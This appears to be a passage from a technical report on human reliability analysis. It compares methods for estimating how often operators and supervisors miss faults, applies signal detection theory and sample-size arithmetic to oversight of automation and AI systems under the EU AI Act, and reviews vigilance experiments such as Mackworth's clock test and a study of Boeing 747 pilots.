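| HEART (1988) | 0.00002 to 0.55, by type of task | Multipliers for bad conditions, which the analyst scales | Published research and judgment |
| CREAM (1998) | 0.07 for an observation not made, 0.2 for a faulty diagnosis | Weights for nine working conditions | Earlier publications, THERP among them |
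| ATHEANA (2000) | None | Experts judge the error in a specified situation | Experts |
| SPAR-H (2005) | 0.01 for diagnosis, 0.001 for action | Multipliers for eight conditions | Largely THERP and comparison with other methods |
| IDHEAS-ECA (2022) | At least 0.0001 for detection and 0.001 for understanding | Higher starting values and weights for 20 conditions | Human error data, interpolation and judgment |

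HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, is the quickest to use. The analyst picks the description that best fits the task, reads off its error probability, and multiplies it for each condition that makes error more likely. Unfamiliarity with a rare but important situation can multiply the probability by up to 17. If the analyst thinks half the full effect applies, the multiplier is 1 + 0.5 × (17 − 1), or 9. The analyst must judge which description fits, which conditions apply and how strongly, but the Energy Institute's *Guidance on quantified human reliability analysis (QHRA)* (2012) observes that a casual reader may not notice these judgments.

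HEART also has a multiplier for long inactivity, which takes up much of a supervisor's shift. It adds 10% to the error probability for the first half hour and 5% for each hour after that, so an eight-hour shift raises the figure by roughly half. On Swain and Guttmann's curve, the chance of missing the meter rises eighteenfold over a shift, from 0.05 to 0.9. Their curve includes habituation to one particular wrong reading, so the two figures do not measure exactly the same thing. Even so, the two methods would give an analyst very different estimates of how hours of watching affect a person.

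SPAR-H, the Standardized Plant Analysis Risk method, separates diagnosis from action and assigns diagnosis a base error probability ten times higher. The analyst divides the error probability by ten if the operator has "extra" time to respond, and by a hundred if the time is "expansive". These reductions make sense for a problem the operator is already working on, but less sense for a fault nobody has noticed, because time to think about a stuck gauge does not help an operator who is unaware of it.

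SLIM-MAUD has no table of tasks. Embrey, Humphreys and colleagues (1984), in *SLIM-MAUD*, describe how a computer program leads a group of experts through a series of comparisons. The experts choose the conditions that matter for a task, weight them by importance, and rate how good each one is at the plant. For example, they might decide that noticing the tank's stuck gauge depends 50% on the display, 30% on training and 20% on workload, and rate these at 0.2, 0.6 and 0.6 on a scale where 1 is ideal. The success likelihood index (SLI) is then

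SLI = 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.40

The index shows how this task compares with others, but it is not yet a probability. The method assumes that the logarithm of the error probability falls in a straight line as the index rises:

log(HEP) = a × SLI + b

Two tasks with known error rates are enough to fix a and b. Suppose a task with an index of 0.9 fails once in a thousand attempts, and a task with an index of 0.2 fails once in ten. The line then gives the stuck gauge an HEP of about 0.027. If the harder task actually fails three times in ten, the same ratings give 0.059. An analyst can probably find a well-measured easy task, such as reading a dial, but a difficult monitoring task with a known error rate is harder to find. Embrey and colleagues discuss having the experts estimate the end points as well, which would make the method rest entirely on judgment.

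In ATHEANA (A Technique for Human Event Analysis), analysts look for circumstances in which a competent operator would probably make a mistake. For the tank, they might imagine a shift handover during a delivery, with a gauge that has stuck before and freed itself each time. Experts then estimate how likely those circumstances are and how likely the mistake is within them. This is closer to how accidents happen than an average over all shifts, but the experts must judge two probabilities. Forester and colleagues report that in the early days an analyst would give a specialist a list of human errors, and the specialist would assign probabilities without knowing much about the accident. They no longer consider that good practice, and want operators, trainers and engineers to help define the situation first.

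The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, is exploring a move from SPAR-H to IDHEAS-ECA for assessing events and faults at plants, according to Hunter, Pan and colleagues. NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, which appeared in October 2022, has the analyst divide an action into detection, understanding, decision-making, execution and coordination between teams. Each stage gets a starting value that depends on how familiar the situation is, how reliable the information is and how complex the task is. Weights for other conditions, such as a poor display or fatigue, can then raise it. The total is

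HEP = 1 − (1 − Pc) × (1 − Pt)

where Pc is the chance that the operator fails at one stage or another, and Pt is the chance that the operator needs more time than there is.

Most of the values come from a database of published human error studies, which is an improvement over two points and a curve. NRC staff filled the remaining gaps in the database by interpolation and judgment. Where studies suggested that a condition harms performance but gave no usable error rate, the staff entered a placeholder weight of 1.1 or 1.2 and warned that the real effect could be smaller or larger. The tables list each value as a single figure with no range, so a user cannot tell from them which values rest on many studies and which on few.

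### The same task under two methods

The tank operator's case allows a simple comparison of THERP's draft figures with those of IDHEAS-ECA. Under IDHEAS-ECA, an analyst would probably put the unalarmed level meter in the class where operators must actively search for the information, which has a detection value of 0.05. A wrong status lamp that no rule, procedure or alarm leads anyone to check belongs in the class with no cue, at 0.1. The stuck gauge matches the entry for inaccurate key information, which is listed under understanding and has a value of 0.3. The figures below assume that conditions are otherwise good.

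| Failure to notice | THERP draft | IDHEAS-ECA |
|---|---|---|
| A single alarm | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Level meter outside its marks, first scan of the shift | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| The same meter, after four scans | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| The same meter, fault appears mid-shift, four scans | 0.46 | 0.05 |
| Gauge stuck at a normal value | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Wrong status lamp | 0.99 | 0.1 |

THERP and the later method give identical figures in the first two rows. This agreement would be stronger evidence that the figures are accurate if both sets came from counts of missed faults, but THERP's figures for these rows are guesses.

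The methods diverge at lower error rates, partly because they divide the task differently. THERP gives a probability of a miss for each glance, so the overall miss rate falls as the operator looks more often. IDHEAS-ECA gives one figure for the whole task and lets the analyst divide it by a recovery factor if the operator will have later opportunities to catch the error. The analyst would need a factor of ten to match THERP's 0.005. NRC staff declined to recommend any factor because they had not studied recovery thoroughly enough. For an earlier method, which covered trained crews following procedures in a control room, experts had estimated factors from 2 to 20. Those factors would give the level meter an error rate between 0.025 and 0.0025.

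The figures for the status lamp are the hardest to reconcile. THERP's figure implies that an operator almost never notices the lamp, while IDHEAS-ECA's implies that an operator notices it nine times in ten. Some of the gap may come from definitions, since THERP's figure describes a passing glance and IDHEAS-ECA's describes a task that the plant relies on someone to do. But a designer deciding whether to add an alarm to the lamp would reach opposite conclusions from the two figures. The lamp is nearly useless as a safeguard for the valve behind it if THERP's figure is right, and about as good as many engineers would accept from an operator if IDHEAS-ECA's is.

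In 2019, six analysts used the IDHEAS-ECA software to calculate error probabilities at an NRC workshop. NRC staff said the exercise showed only that people could use the tables and software, and did not validate the method. Researchers have since compared several methods with the performance of real crews on simulators.

### How rules deal with the missing number

One crude way process-safety engineers cope is to limit how much risk reduction a company may attribute to the operator. The Energy Institute quotes the guidance to the then-current edition of IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic safety systems in the process industries. Under that guidance, a company may claim that an operator's response to an alarm reduces a risk by up to a factor of ten without designing the arrangement to the full standard. It should still write down the required response, allow enough time for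 it and train the operator. To claim more, the company has to bring the whole chain under the standard, including the sensor, the alarm, the operator and the valve or pump the operator uses.

The limit caps how much an overoptimistic estimate of operator reliability can lower the calculated risk, but it is little guide to how often operators actually fail. In the earlier tank example, a factor of ten for the operator gave one overflow in 10,000 years. THERP's 0.0001 for a single alarm would give one in ten million years, based on a number that had no data behind it. The factor of ten also has to cover equipment failures. If the sensor, alarm and valve together fail 5% of the time, the operator can fail only about 5% of the time before the whole chain falls short of a factor of ten.

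Companies can come to treat a cap as a standard allowance, but an operator who has two minutes to respond to one of forty alarms may not deserve credit for a factor of ten, or even a factor of two. The Energy Institute therefore asks for a justification at every level of credit, and warns that an error probability that looks cautious can still mislead if the analyst has overlooked dependence.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems but sets no maximum miss rate and prescribes no method for measuring one. Companies must design these systems, which include some that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, detect malfunctions, override their output and stop them. Those people must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which means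 following an automated recommendation, or taking the absence of one as a sign that nothing is wrong, despite available evidence to the contrary. A company could install a clear display, a warning about over-reliance and a stop button, and still not know what share of bad outputs its reviewers catch.

The article goes further for AI systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. With some exceptions for policing and border control, at least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. Separate confirmation matters because two reviewers who look at the same pair of photographs and the same match score may well make the same mistake. Under THERP's moderate dependence, a second reviewer would repeat at least one in seven of the first reviewer's errors.

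The Act originally applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, and to AI in products such as machinery a year later. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, respectively. The date for each system therefore depends on its type and on the outcome of that proposal.

### How far to trust the judgments

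The best argument for using expert judgment is that a regulator has to decide whether the tank may operate this year and cannot wait for enough data. If its level control fails dangerously once in ten years, as in the earlier example, observing a hundred failures would take a thousand years. Leaving the operator out of the calculation still requires an assumption, that the operator always fails, and assuming that the operator always succeeds would be worse. Swain and Guttmann at least published their guess of 0.95 and explained where it came from, so anyone can replace it with 0.5 and see how the result changes.

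Many decisions also need only a ranking of the options. In the model of inspection rounds, five operators taking turns found the valve 92% of the time, compared with 20% for one operator going every day. If the first-day chance is halved, the figures fall to about 72% and 10%, and a plant manager would still rotate the operators. The Energy Institute similarly says that the real value of an analysis often lies in understanding the task, and that the probability can only ever be a best estimate. For example, someone who walks through the job with the operators may discover that the gauge and its alarm share a sensor, which is useful to know whatever the estimated probability.

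Ranking has limits, though. Suppose the manager can afford either a better level display or a second high-level switch. If the operator misses 0.5% of faults, a better display can hardly reduce the risk further and the switch may be the better buy, but if the operator misses 15%, the display may well be. The better choice can change within the range of miss rates that the evidence allows, so here the manager needs something close to the true rate.

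The first objection to relying on these numbers is weak validation. Embrey and colleagues wrote that engineers would naturally judge a method by whether its predictions match error rates in real plants, but that many of the most important errors have often never occurred before. The Energy Institute cites a British review that identified 72 methods, 17 of which looked potentially useful to the regulator. Nine of those 17 were publicly available, and none of the nine had been conclusively validated. Agreement among methods is also weak evidence, because several of them are partly based on THERP.

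The Energy Institute warns that people come to treat a calculated probability as an accurate picture of the risk, even if the analysts who produced it knew better. According to Swain and Guttmann, reliability analysts in weapons work had for many years used 0.01 for almost every human action because they had nothing more specific. Swain and Guttmann hoped to do better, and tried to make their own estimates err on the pessimistic side. But when nobody has measured a task, it is hard to know whether an estimate is pessimistic. A 0.95 chance of spotting one wrong meter when glancing over a whole control room, for example, does not seem especially pessimistic.

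The objection that seems hardest to answer is that experts have had little chance to learn how often operators miss faults. An experienced operator has misread plenty of gauges and usually found out soon afterwards, so experience has corrected that operator's guess about misreading. But a missed fault may clear itself, or the next shift may fix it without telling anyone. The operator then remembers only the faults that somebody caught and the few that caused trouble. Asking more experts, or asking them more systematically, averages out their individual quirks but does not recover the misses that none of them heard about.

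## Theory: why a supervisor's error rate is not a fixed quantity

Several theoretical arguments suggest that a supervisor has no single miss rate, because the rate depends on what that person has learned to expect, how often the automation fails and which cases it gets wrong. Engineers who estimate an operator's miss rate usually treat it like a pump's failure rate, as a fixed number they could eventually find with better data.

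### Operators who redefine the task

*Notes on human factors problems in process plant reliability and safety prediction* (Taylor and Rasmussen, 1976) describes how engineers predict the reliability of equipment. They divide a machine into parts and assume that each part does the same job in every machine. A resistor works the same way in a radio as in a reactor, so failures in one predict failures in the other. Engineers must apply this assumption with some care even to hardware, because a relay may have to close a circuit in one machine and break it in another, with very different chances of failure. THERP applies the same procedure to people, using subtasks instead of parts.

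But people can change the job. In Rasmussen's example, a power-station operator has an instruction to disconnect load if the frequency meter shows less than 58 cycles per second, to save the generator. Suppose every low reading this operator has seen came from a bad meter. The operator may reasonably change the instruction to "if the meter shows less than 58, recalibrate it", and then lose a generator the first time a low reading is correct. Rasmussen reports that this happened at one stage of the American blackout of 1965.

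An assessor who tested this operator on meters would find nothing wrong, because the operator reads the number correctly and responds promptly. But the operator is doing a different task from the one in the instructions. Applying a multiplier for stress or poor lighting, or collecting another thousand meter readings, would not correct the estimated error rate.

An appendix of incidents describes a similar case at a nuclear reactor. Staff had blocked several hundred coolant tubes with rubber disks for a test and afterwards left seven disks behind. They located the disks by checking each tube's pressure gauge, but overlooked one gauge. In a later test that gauge clearly showed the blockage, but the shift supervisor did not recognise it. A mechanic adjusted the gauge until it read mid-scale, and a fuel element melted.

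Rasmussen qualified this argument by saying that predictions go systematically wrong unless the analyst knows about the redefinition. An assessor could ask operators what they do about a low reading, or look up how often the meter has been wrong. That would give an error probability for these operators, with this meter and this history, but that probability might no longer hold a year after the plant bought a better meter.

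Rasmussen's other objection was that failure data from an everyday task have no relation to the same task done rarely, and that analysts should not use performance-shaping factors to convert one into the other. Someone who closes a valve every day does it almost without thinking, but someone who has to close it once in ten years, during an emergency, must first recognise the situation and work out what to do. This objection rules out much of what Swain and Guttmann later did with their multipliers of two and five. "No relation" seems too strong, since an operator who can't find the valve on an ordinary day won't find it in an emergency either. The everyday error rate is probably a minimum for the emergency rate, though perhaps too low to be useful.

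Taylor, who wrote the second half of the Risø report, added that trained operators treat a whole sequence of actions as one. They often carry it out more reliably than an analyst would predict by adding up the steps, and their errors come from choosing the wrong sequence. Suppose an operator picks the wrong procedure three times in a thousand and then presses all five of its buttons. Each button press has an error rate of 0.003, and all five presses are wrong together at that same rate. An analyst who assumed the presses were independent would multiply the five rates and predict that this happens only about twice in ten trillion attempts. THERP can allow for such dependence if the analyst anticipates it, but according to Taylor it covers only some kinds.

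### Designing a task that can be predicted

Neither Taylor nor Rasmussen concluded that operators are impossible to predict. Rasmussen thought an analyst could predict how an operator performs a task if the operator knows it well, keeps up the skill through frequent use or exercise, and gets a separate cue from the system for each step. For freer tasks, such as working out what has gone wrong, an analyst cannot predict the operator's actions but may still be able to predict the result if the operator can undo mistakes and follows a predictable procedure for checking whether the actions worked.

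The designer can therefore give the supervisor a job that meets these conditions. Every fault that could make the tank overflow raises the level, and the level takes time to rise. The designer adds an alarm at seven metres with its own sensor, and the operator's only instruction is to close the inlet when it sounds. Closing the inlet must be safe. Nobody then has to list the possible faults or predict whether the operator will notice each one. If the level passes seven metres twice a year, and the alarm, operator and valve together fail one time in a hundred, the tank overflows at most once in 50 years on average.

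Operators can also rehearse this job. Ten operators who each answer one test alarm a week produce 520 responses a year, each with a clear cue, a known right answer and a visible action. According to Rasmussen, a numerical safety analysis of nuclear plants that included human performance was possible only because the plants made extensive use of automatic protective systems.

Taylor called a version of this approach "limited operator responsibility". Operators have considerable freedom in everyday running, provided they get enough feedback to confirm their own decisions. Safety procedures are few, prompted by cues and highly trained. This approach requires the designer to foresee every unsafe state, including those caused by design mistakes. At Buncefield, for example, three alarms depended on one gauge. Taylor considered such thorough design too expensive for most process plants of the time.

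This seems to be the best reply to the Risø argument, but it works by narrowing the task being assessed. The plant gets a usable error rate for responding to the seven-metre alarm, but not for noticing the stuck gauge an hour earlier. Some automation also has no equivalent of a tank level. A program that rejects job applicants does harm one decision at a time, and no single reading gives advance warning of all its mistakes.

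### How rare failures raise the miss rate

Signal detection theory gives a different reason for the miss rate to vary, one that applies even to a supervisor who never redefines anything. In this theory, each case produces some amount of evidence that the automation has failed. The amounts form two overlapping bell curves, one for normal cases and one with a higher average for failures. The distance between the averages, in standard deviations, is the supervisor's sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"). The supervisor reports a failure when the evidence reaches a threshold called the criterion. Raising the criterion produces fewer false alarms and more misses.

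Maniscalco, Charles and Peters (2024), in *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory*, give the criterion that makes the largest share of decisions correct. If p is the proportion of cases that are failures, and the scale starts at the average of the normal cases, then

best criterion = d′/2 + ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′

where ln is the natural logarithm. Take an observer with a d′ of 2. When half the cases are failures, the logarithm is zero and the best criterion is 1, midway between the two averages. This observer misses 16% of failures and raises a false alarm on 16% of normal cases.

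If only one case in a hundred is a failure, the best criterion rises to 3.3, because the logarithm of 99 is about 4.6. The average failure produces evidence of only 2, and about 90% of failures fall short of the criterion. The best criterion is higher because most mildly suspicious cases are now harmless, not because the observer's eyesight, training or alertness has changed.

Over 10,000 cases, 100 of them failures, this observer makes about 95 errors: 90 misses and 5 false alarms. Keeping the old criterion would cut the misses to 16 but add nearly 1,600 false alarms. With no supervision, all 100 failures would be missed, so ideal supervision reduces the total number of errors by only about 5.

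Of course, a plant does not employ a supervisor to maximise the share of correct decisions. Maniscalco and colleagues stress that a criterion can be best only for a stated goal, and they extend the formula to unequal payoffs. If a miss costs R times as much as a false alarm, the formula becomes

best criterion = d′/2 + (ln[(1 − p)/p] − ln R) / d′

With a d′ of 2 and one failure in a hundred cases, it gives these results:

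| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Failures missed | Normal cases with a false alarm | False alarms per failure caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.05% | 0.5 |
| 10 | 56% | 1.6% | 3.6 |
| 100 | 16% | 16% | 19 |
| 1,000 | 1.6% | 56% | 57 |

If a missed fault is expensive enough, the supervisor should act on a warning even when faults are rare, but will then interrupt the plant many times for nothing. Managers see every needless shutdown and few of the misses, so a supervisor may learn to act as if R were small. Taylor observed that operators who see a sign of a very improbable accident tend to blame the instrument, judging by probability rather than risk. The operator with the frequency meter fits this description. If one low reading in 200 is real, recalibrating the meter is the right response 199 times out of 200, but it is still the wrong policy if losing a generator costs more than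 about 200 needless disconnections.

These results are for an ideal observer who knows how often failures occur and how serious they are. Real supervisors know neither exactly, and only experiments with rare targets can show how closely people follow the pattern. The figures also depend heavily on d′. At a d′ of 4, the same drop in the failure rate, from one in two to one in a hundred, raises the miss rate from 2% to 20%.

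Sensitivity also differs from one failure to the next. With the criterion at 3.3, a supervisor misses about 4% of obvious failures (d′ = 5) and about 99% of subtle ones (d′ = 1). Two plants with equally good operators can have very different miss rates if one has mostly burst pipes and the other mostly drifting sensors.

A miss rate on its own therefore says little about how good the supervisor is. Two inspectors may each catch 84% of failures, one with false alarms on 2% of normal cases and the other on 50%. The first has a d′ of 3 and the second a d′ of 1. An assessor calculates this from

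d′ = z(share of failures caught) − z(false alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so that z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.5) is 0. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, point out that the method breaks down when people raise almost no false alarms. If the share of failures caught then drops during a shift, the supervisor may have become less sensitive or merely more reluctant to report, and the data cannot distinguish the two.

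Sensitivity may be more stable than the miss rate, which may offer a way around the shortage of real failures. An assessor could measure d′ in a test with plenty of failures, then count false alarms at work, where normal cases are plentiful. Suppose the test gives a d′ of 2, and the supervisor raises five false alarms in 10,000 normal cases at work. That false alarm rate puts the criterion at about 3.3, which implies a miss rate of about 90%, even though nobody has observed a real failure. The estimate is good only if the test failures are as hard to spot as real ones and the bell curve holds far out in its tail. Both assumptions are difficult to check, but they are more definite than a bare guess at the miss rate.

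*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) uses the same theory to describe how people detect inaccurate or unfair AI outputs. A warning about automation bias may only lower the reviewer's criterion, so that the reviewer catches more bad outputs and rejects more good ones without getting any better at telling them apart. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) separates the criterion from the ability to tell good outputs from bad in language models that check recommendations from other AI systems. It proposes that a longer record of how a recommendation came about makes the checker readier to reject it, even when it is correct. If people react similarly, changing the format of the AI's output could alter a supervisor's miss rate while the AI's accuracy stayed the same.

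### How many failures a test would need

An assessor might skip the theory, wait for failures and count how many the supervisor misses. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent demands is (1 − m)ⁿ, which equals 0.05 when m is about 3/n. So after 100 demands without a miss, the assessor can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 3%.

The table shows what this means for automation that fails once in 10,000 hours.

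| Miss rate to rule out | Demands needed, with no misses | Hours of operation | Years at one plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 290,000 | 33 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 3 million | 340 |
| 0.003 | about 1,000 | 10 million | 1,140 |
| 0.001 | about 3,000 | 30 million | 3,400 |

The 0.003 row gives the handbook's error rate for reading a meter. Showing that a supervisor notices failures that reliably would take more than 1,100 years of operation at the plant.

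Even then, a good supervisor would often fail the test. Someone with a true miss rate of 0.001, a third of the maximum allowed, has only a 37% chance of completing 1,000 demands without a miss. A single miss raises the number of demands needed to about 1,600.

Pooling the records of a hundred identical plants shortens the wait to about eleven years, provided the software stays the same. Pooling also makes the assumption of independence harder to defend. Suppose 50 supervisors face 20 failures each, and nearly all misses come from the occasional supervisor who has misunderstood the display. The sample is then closer to 50 independent observations than to 1,000. Even if the record shows no misses, up to about 6% of supervisors could have misunderstood the display.

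The arithmetic is much less of a problem when testing a computer. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) design tests in which job candidates work with an AI assistant. To find out how often the AI would pass by itself, they run it repeatedly on a question beforehand. They decide how many runs they need using exact binomial bounds, a more precise form of the 3/n calculation. In their grading tests, one in 155 candidates who merely copied the AI's answer reached the passing standard, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%. If that range is too wide, they can add more runs. Repeating a test is harder with a human supervisor, who will probably remember a planted fault after seeing it once.

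Peh and colleagues also draw on older research into performance tests, which found that people's scores depend heavily on which tasks they are given. Testing supervisors on a stuck gauge a thousand times would therefore reveal little about how many of them would notice a leaking valve. The test needs to include many kinds of failure, each presented enough times.

An assessor can test a supervisor by planting artificial failures, but this makes failures more frequent. Suppose real failures make up one case in 10,000 and the assessor raises the total to one in a hundred. For the ideal observer with a d′ of 2 who treats misses and false alarms as equally bad, the best criterion falls from 5.6 to 3.3, and the miss rate falls from nearly 100% to 90%. Real people may respond more or less strongly than that, but the test would still tend to underestimate the supervisor's usual miss rate. An employer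 can avoid this problem by planting failures permanently, so that they are as frequent in normal work as in the test.

However, not every decision needs a miss rate as low as 0.003. A company that wants credit only for a miss rate of 0.1 needs 29 demands without a miss, which it could arrange in a simulator within weeks. The sample-size problem is severe for claims of very high reliability but fairly mild for modest ones.

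### When the person and the automation fail on the same cases

A supervisor needs to step in only when the automation has failed, so their accuracy over all cases can be badly misleading. For example, an AI system might check 1,000 head scans for bleeding, 100 of them difficult, and get 41 of the difficult scans and 9 of the easy ones wrong. A radiologist who reads the same scans without seeing the AI's answers might make the same number of errors in each group. Both would then have an overall error rate of 5%.

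If the radiologist's errors were independent of the AI's, the radiologist would be wrong on 5% of the AI's 50 errors, or two or three scans. But the same scans are difficult for both. The radiologist gets 41% of difficult scans wrong, including about 17 of the 41 difficult scans the AI got wrong, and hardly any of the easy ones. The radiologist therefore misses about 34% of the AI's errors, nearly seven times the radiologist's ordinary error rate of 5%, even though neither has influenced the other.

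Suppose the developer then corrects all nine of the AI's errors on easy scans. The AI now makes 41 errors, and the radiologist still misses about 17 of them. The miss rate has risen to 41% even though the radiologist has not changed, and the number of wrong diagnoses that get past both has barely changed. Improving automation can therefore make its supervisor look worse, because the remaining errors are harder to catch.

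Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, assumes that the supervisor's error rate is fixed. He objects to a study that judged AI models unsafe for laboratories because they recognised fewer than 70% of hazards. He argues that an imperfect AI can still help if it catches hazards that a tired researcher overlooks. In one of his examples, the researcher misses 20% of hazards and the AI misses 40%. He multiplies the two rates and concludes that 8% of hazards are missed by both.

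In this example the AI checks the person, as Radpour intends. When a person supervises the AI, the order is reversed, and THERP's formula for moderate dependence gives the person a miss rate of (1 + 6 × 0.2)/7, or 31.4%, on the hazards the AI has missed. Together they miss 0.4 × 0.314, or about 12.6%, which is over 50% more than the 8% they would miss if their errors were independent. With the AI second, the same formula gives 9.7%. Neither figure is a measurement, and the difference between them is an artefact of the formula, which Swain and Guttmann built mainly for small error probabilities.

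Given only the two error rates, the share of hazards that get past both the researcher and the AI could be anywhere from 0 to 20%. It is 0 if they never overlook the same hazard, and 20% if the AI overlooks everything the researcher does, in which case the AI adds nothing. The 8% figure also depends on the researcher acting on every correct warning. If the researcher dismisses a quarter of them, the figure rises to 11%, even if the two sets of errors are independent.

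Radpour grants that correlated errors are the most dangerous case, especially when people defer to an AI that is wrong. He argues that an AI in an advisory role makes errors largely unrelated to human lapses of attention. This is plausible for lapses caused by tiredness, since software does not tire, but less plausible for a hazard missing from both the researcher's notes and the AI's input. He also cites clinical research in which AI support reduced diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%. This is better evidence than multiplying error rates because it comes from people and AI working together, so it already reflects any dependence between their errors.

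### Predicting glances and predicting interventions

A supervisor who decides to act can still do the wrong thing. Taylor complained that reliability models gave the probability of doing a task correctly but did not describe the dangerous things an operator might do instead. In one of the Risø cases, an operator starting up a plant was controlling its temperature by switching the secondary cooling pumps on and off. The temperature fell too low while the operator was on the telephone, and the operator switched off the primary pumps, which shut the plant down. The switches were far apart, but in another routine the operator switched the primary pumps on and off while talking by telephone to a colleague in the basement, and the call may have triggered that habit. An analyst would probably not have listed this error in advance.

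Taylor proposed making the list of possible operator errors finite. He assumed that an operator can only press buttons and turn knobs, and may add an action, omit one, swap two, act on the wrong control, or slip into part of another procedure. For a ten-step procedure in a control room with 50 buttons and 20 other procedures of the same length, these rules produce about 3,100 possible single errors, two-thirds of them slips into another procedure, and millions of possible pairs. An analyst with a computer could search the list for dangerous outcomes, and a designer could then block them with interlocks. But nobody has error rates for the 3,100 entries, and Taylor acknowledged that the method does not cover errors of decision or procedures that operators invent on the spot.

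Where operators look is much easier to predict. John Senders, who studied how people watch instruments, started from a theorem in communications engineering. To reconstruct a varying signal from separate samples, one has to sample it at least twice as often as its highest frequency, called its bandwidth. A pointer with a bandwidth of 0.32 cycles per second therefore needs about 0.64 glances a second. Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter (2018), in *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited*, describe his first test, in which five students watched four dials for an hour a day over 30 days and pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a limit. The results fitted a straight line closely:

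glances per second = 0.05 + 2.44 × bandwidth

The predicted slope was 2. When five high-school students watched six dials, the line was just as straight, but the slope fell to 0.61. The students looked at the slow dials more often than the theory predicted and at the fast ones less often. Senders suggested that people forget the state of slow dials and have to look again. The bandwidths add up to 1.2 cycles per second in both experiments, so the theory predicts 2.4 glances per second in each, but the fitted lines give about 3.1 with four dials and 1.8 with six. Senders, Elkind and colleagues (1966), in *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers*, concluded that their results strongly supported the simple theory, but told analysts to keep its limits in mind.

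Eisma and colleagues repeated the six-dial experiment with 86 students and an eye tracker, and got results close to the original. They could also see what each pointer was doing during each glance, which 1960s equipment could not record. The students responded to the position and speed of the pointers rather than looking at regular intervals. They followed the theory more closely when the fast dials were in the middle of the display. Senders had anticipated this response to the pointers. *On Senders's models of visual sampling behavior* lists the three models in his thesis, including a conditional model in which what people have just seen affects when they look again.

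This success depended on a closed task, in which the experimenters chose every bandwidth and the only action was to press a key. On a well-controlled tank the level hardly moves, so its bandwidth is close to zero and under the model the operator has almost no reason to look. Checking once an hour is enough for a level whose fastest swings take two hours, but a tank that fills from five metres to eight in 40 minutes can overflow between checks. A stuck gauge is worse, because its pointer doesn't move and so has no bandwidth at all. The model also predicts only where people look, and an operator can look straight at a wrong reading without recognising that it is wrong.

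*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) aims to cover both monitoring and intervention. It too treats the monitoring of AI as signal detection, with three requirements: the relevant information must be available, the overseer must notice it, and the overseer must interpret it correctly. Intervention adds two more: the overseer must have the authority and skill to act, and an action must be feasible in the circumstances. If each of these five conditions held 90% of the time, independently, all five would hold only 59% of the time. The list also helps to locate a problem. For example, when a stuck sensor supplies the only reading, the information is unavailable and d′ is zero, so training cannot help the operator notice.

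The framework is a guide to designing oversight and doesn't give probabilities for its preconditions. When the group applied it to a hiring system, they found a risk that two official overseers would each leave responsibility to the other. An assessor who treated the two as independent checks would have missed this risk.

Gaube and colleagues leave open how to evaluate whether oversight works. This is difficult partly because some failures exist only across many cases. A reviewer may find nothing wrong with the rejection of one job applicant, while someone who examines a thousand decisions can see that the system rejects women more often than equally qualified men. Before calculating a miss rate, an assessor would have to decide whether the reviewer had missed hundreds of failures, one failure or none.

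## Laboratory experiments on people monitoring automation

Because real failures are scarce, experimenters create their own. They decide in advance when something will go wrong, so they know the right answer at every moment and can count missed failures much as Murrell counted misread meters. Most participants are students, who may see more failures in an afternoon than the tank's operator sees in a year.

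### Keeping watch

The British psychologist Norman Mackworth began this work in the 1940s at the request of the Royal Air Force, which suspected that attention flagged over a long watch. Noyes's short history of the subject describes the clock test that Mackworth devised in 1948. Military personnel watched a clock-like device whose hand moved in single steps, and had to spot the occasional double step. Their detections fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly for the rest of the two-hour session. They also took longer to respond.

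A 10% fall in detections can mean a large rise in misses. If someone first catches 85 of 100 double steps and then catches 10% fewer, they catch 76 or 77, and their misses rise from 15 to 23 or 24. HEART's multiplier for inactivity also uses 10% for the first half hour, but it applies that increase to the error probability, so the 15 misses would rise only to 16 or 17.

Mackworth found that shorter watches, breaks and feedback all helped his observers, and that amphetamines helped for a while. The observers had nothing to do except watch, which is unusual at work. In *Vigilance impossible*, Casner and Schooler (2015) tested a more realistic job. They put 16 working Boeing 747 pilots, with an average of nearly 18,000 flying hours each, in a full-motion simulator as the "pilot monitoring". This pilot keeps watch while the other one flies, and has to call out as the aircraft approaches each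 assigned altitude. Nine callouts were due over three stretches of flight averaging 16.5 minutes each, or about one every five and a half minutes.

The pilots missed 35 of 142 callouts, or 25%, and only one pilot made all nine. From a sample this size, the true miss rate for such pilots could easily be anywhere from 18% to 32%. The pilots did no worse at the end of a flight than at the beginning. The flights were short, but Casner and Schooler point out that most of the decline in performance in laboratory studies appears within the first 15 minutes.

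The researchers' explanation is that the pilots never had a long, unbroken watch. They were often talking or using the equipment, and they made only 42% of the callouts that came due at those times, compared with 82% when they were free. They also daydreamed. About every two minutes the experimenter asked what they were thinking about, and 36% of the answers had nothing to do with the flight. On arrivals, where callouts follow one another without a break, pilots made 68% of their callouts before reporting unrelated thoughts, compared with 91% before reporting thoughts about the flight. On approaches, which leave gaps between callouts, the pattern reversed, apparently because pilots saved their daydreaming for the gaps.

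The same pilots took turns as the pilot flying and the pilot monitoring. With the autopilot at its highest setting, both pilots do little except watch it, yet their thoughts strayed on 21% of occasions when they were the pilot flying and 41% when they were the pilot monitoring. Whether the other pilot used the autopilot or flew by hand made no significant difference to how often the monitoring pilot's thoughts strayed. Pilots seem to have paid more attention when they were in charge of the aircraft than when they were watching over someone else.

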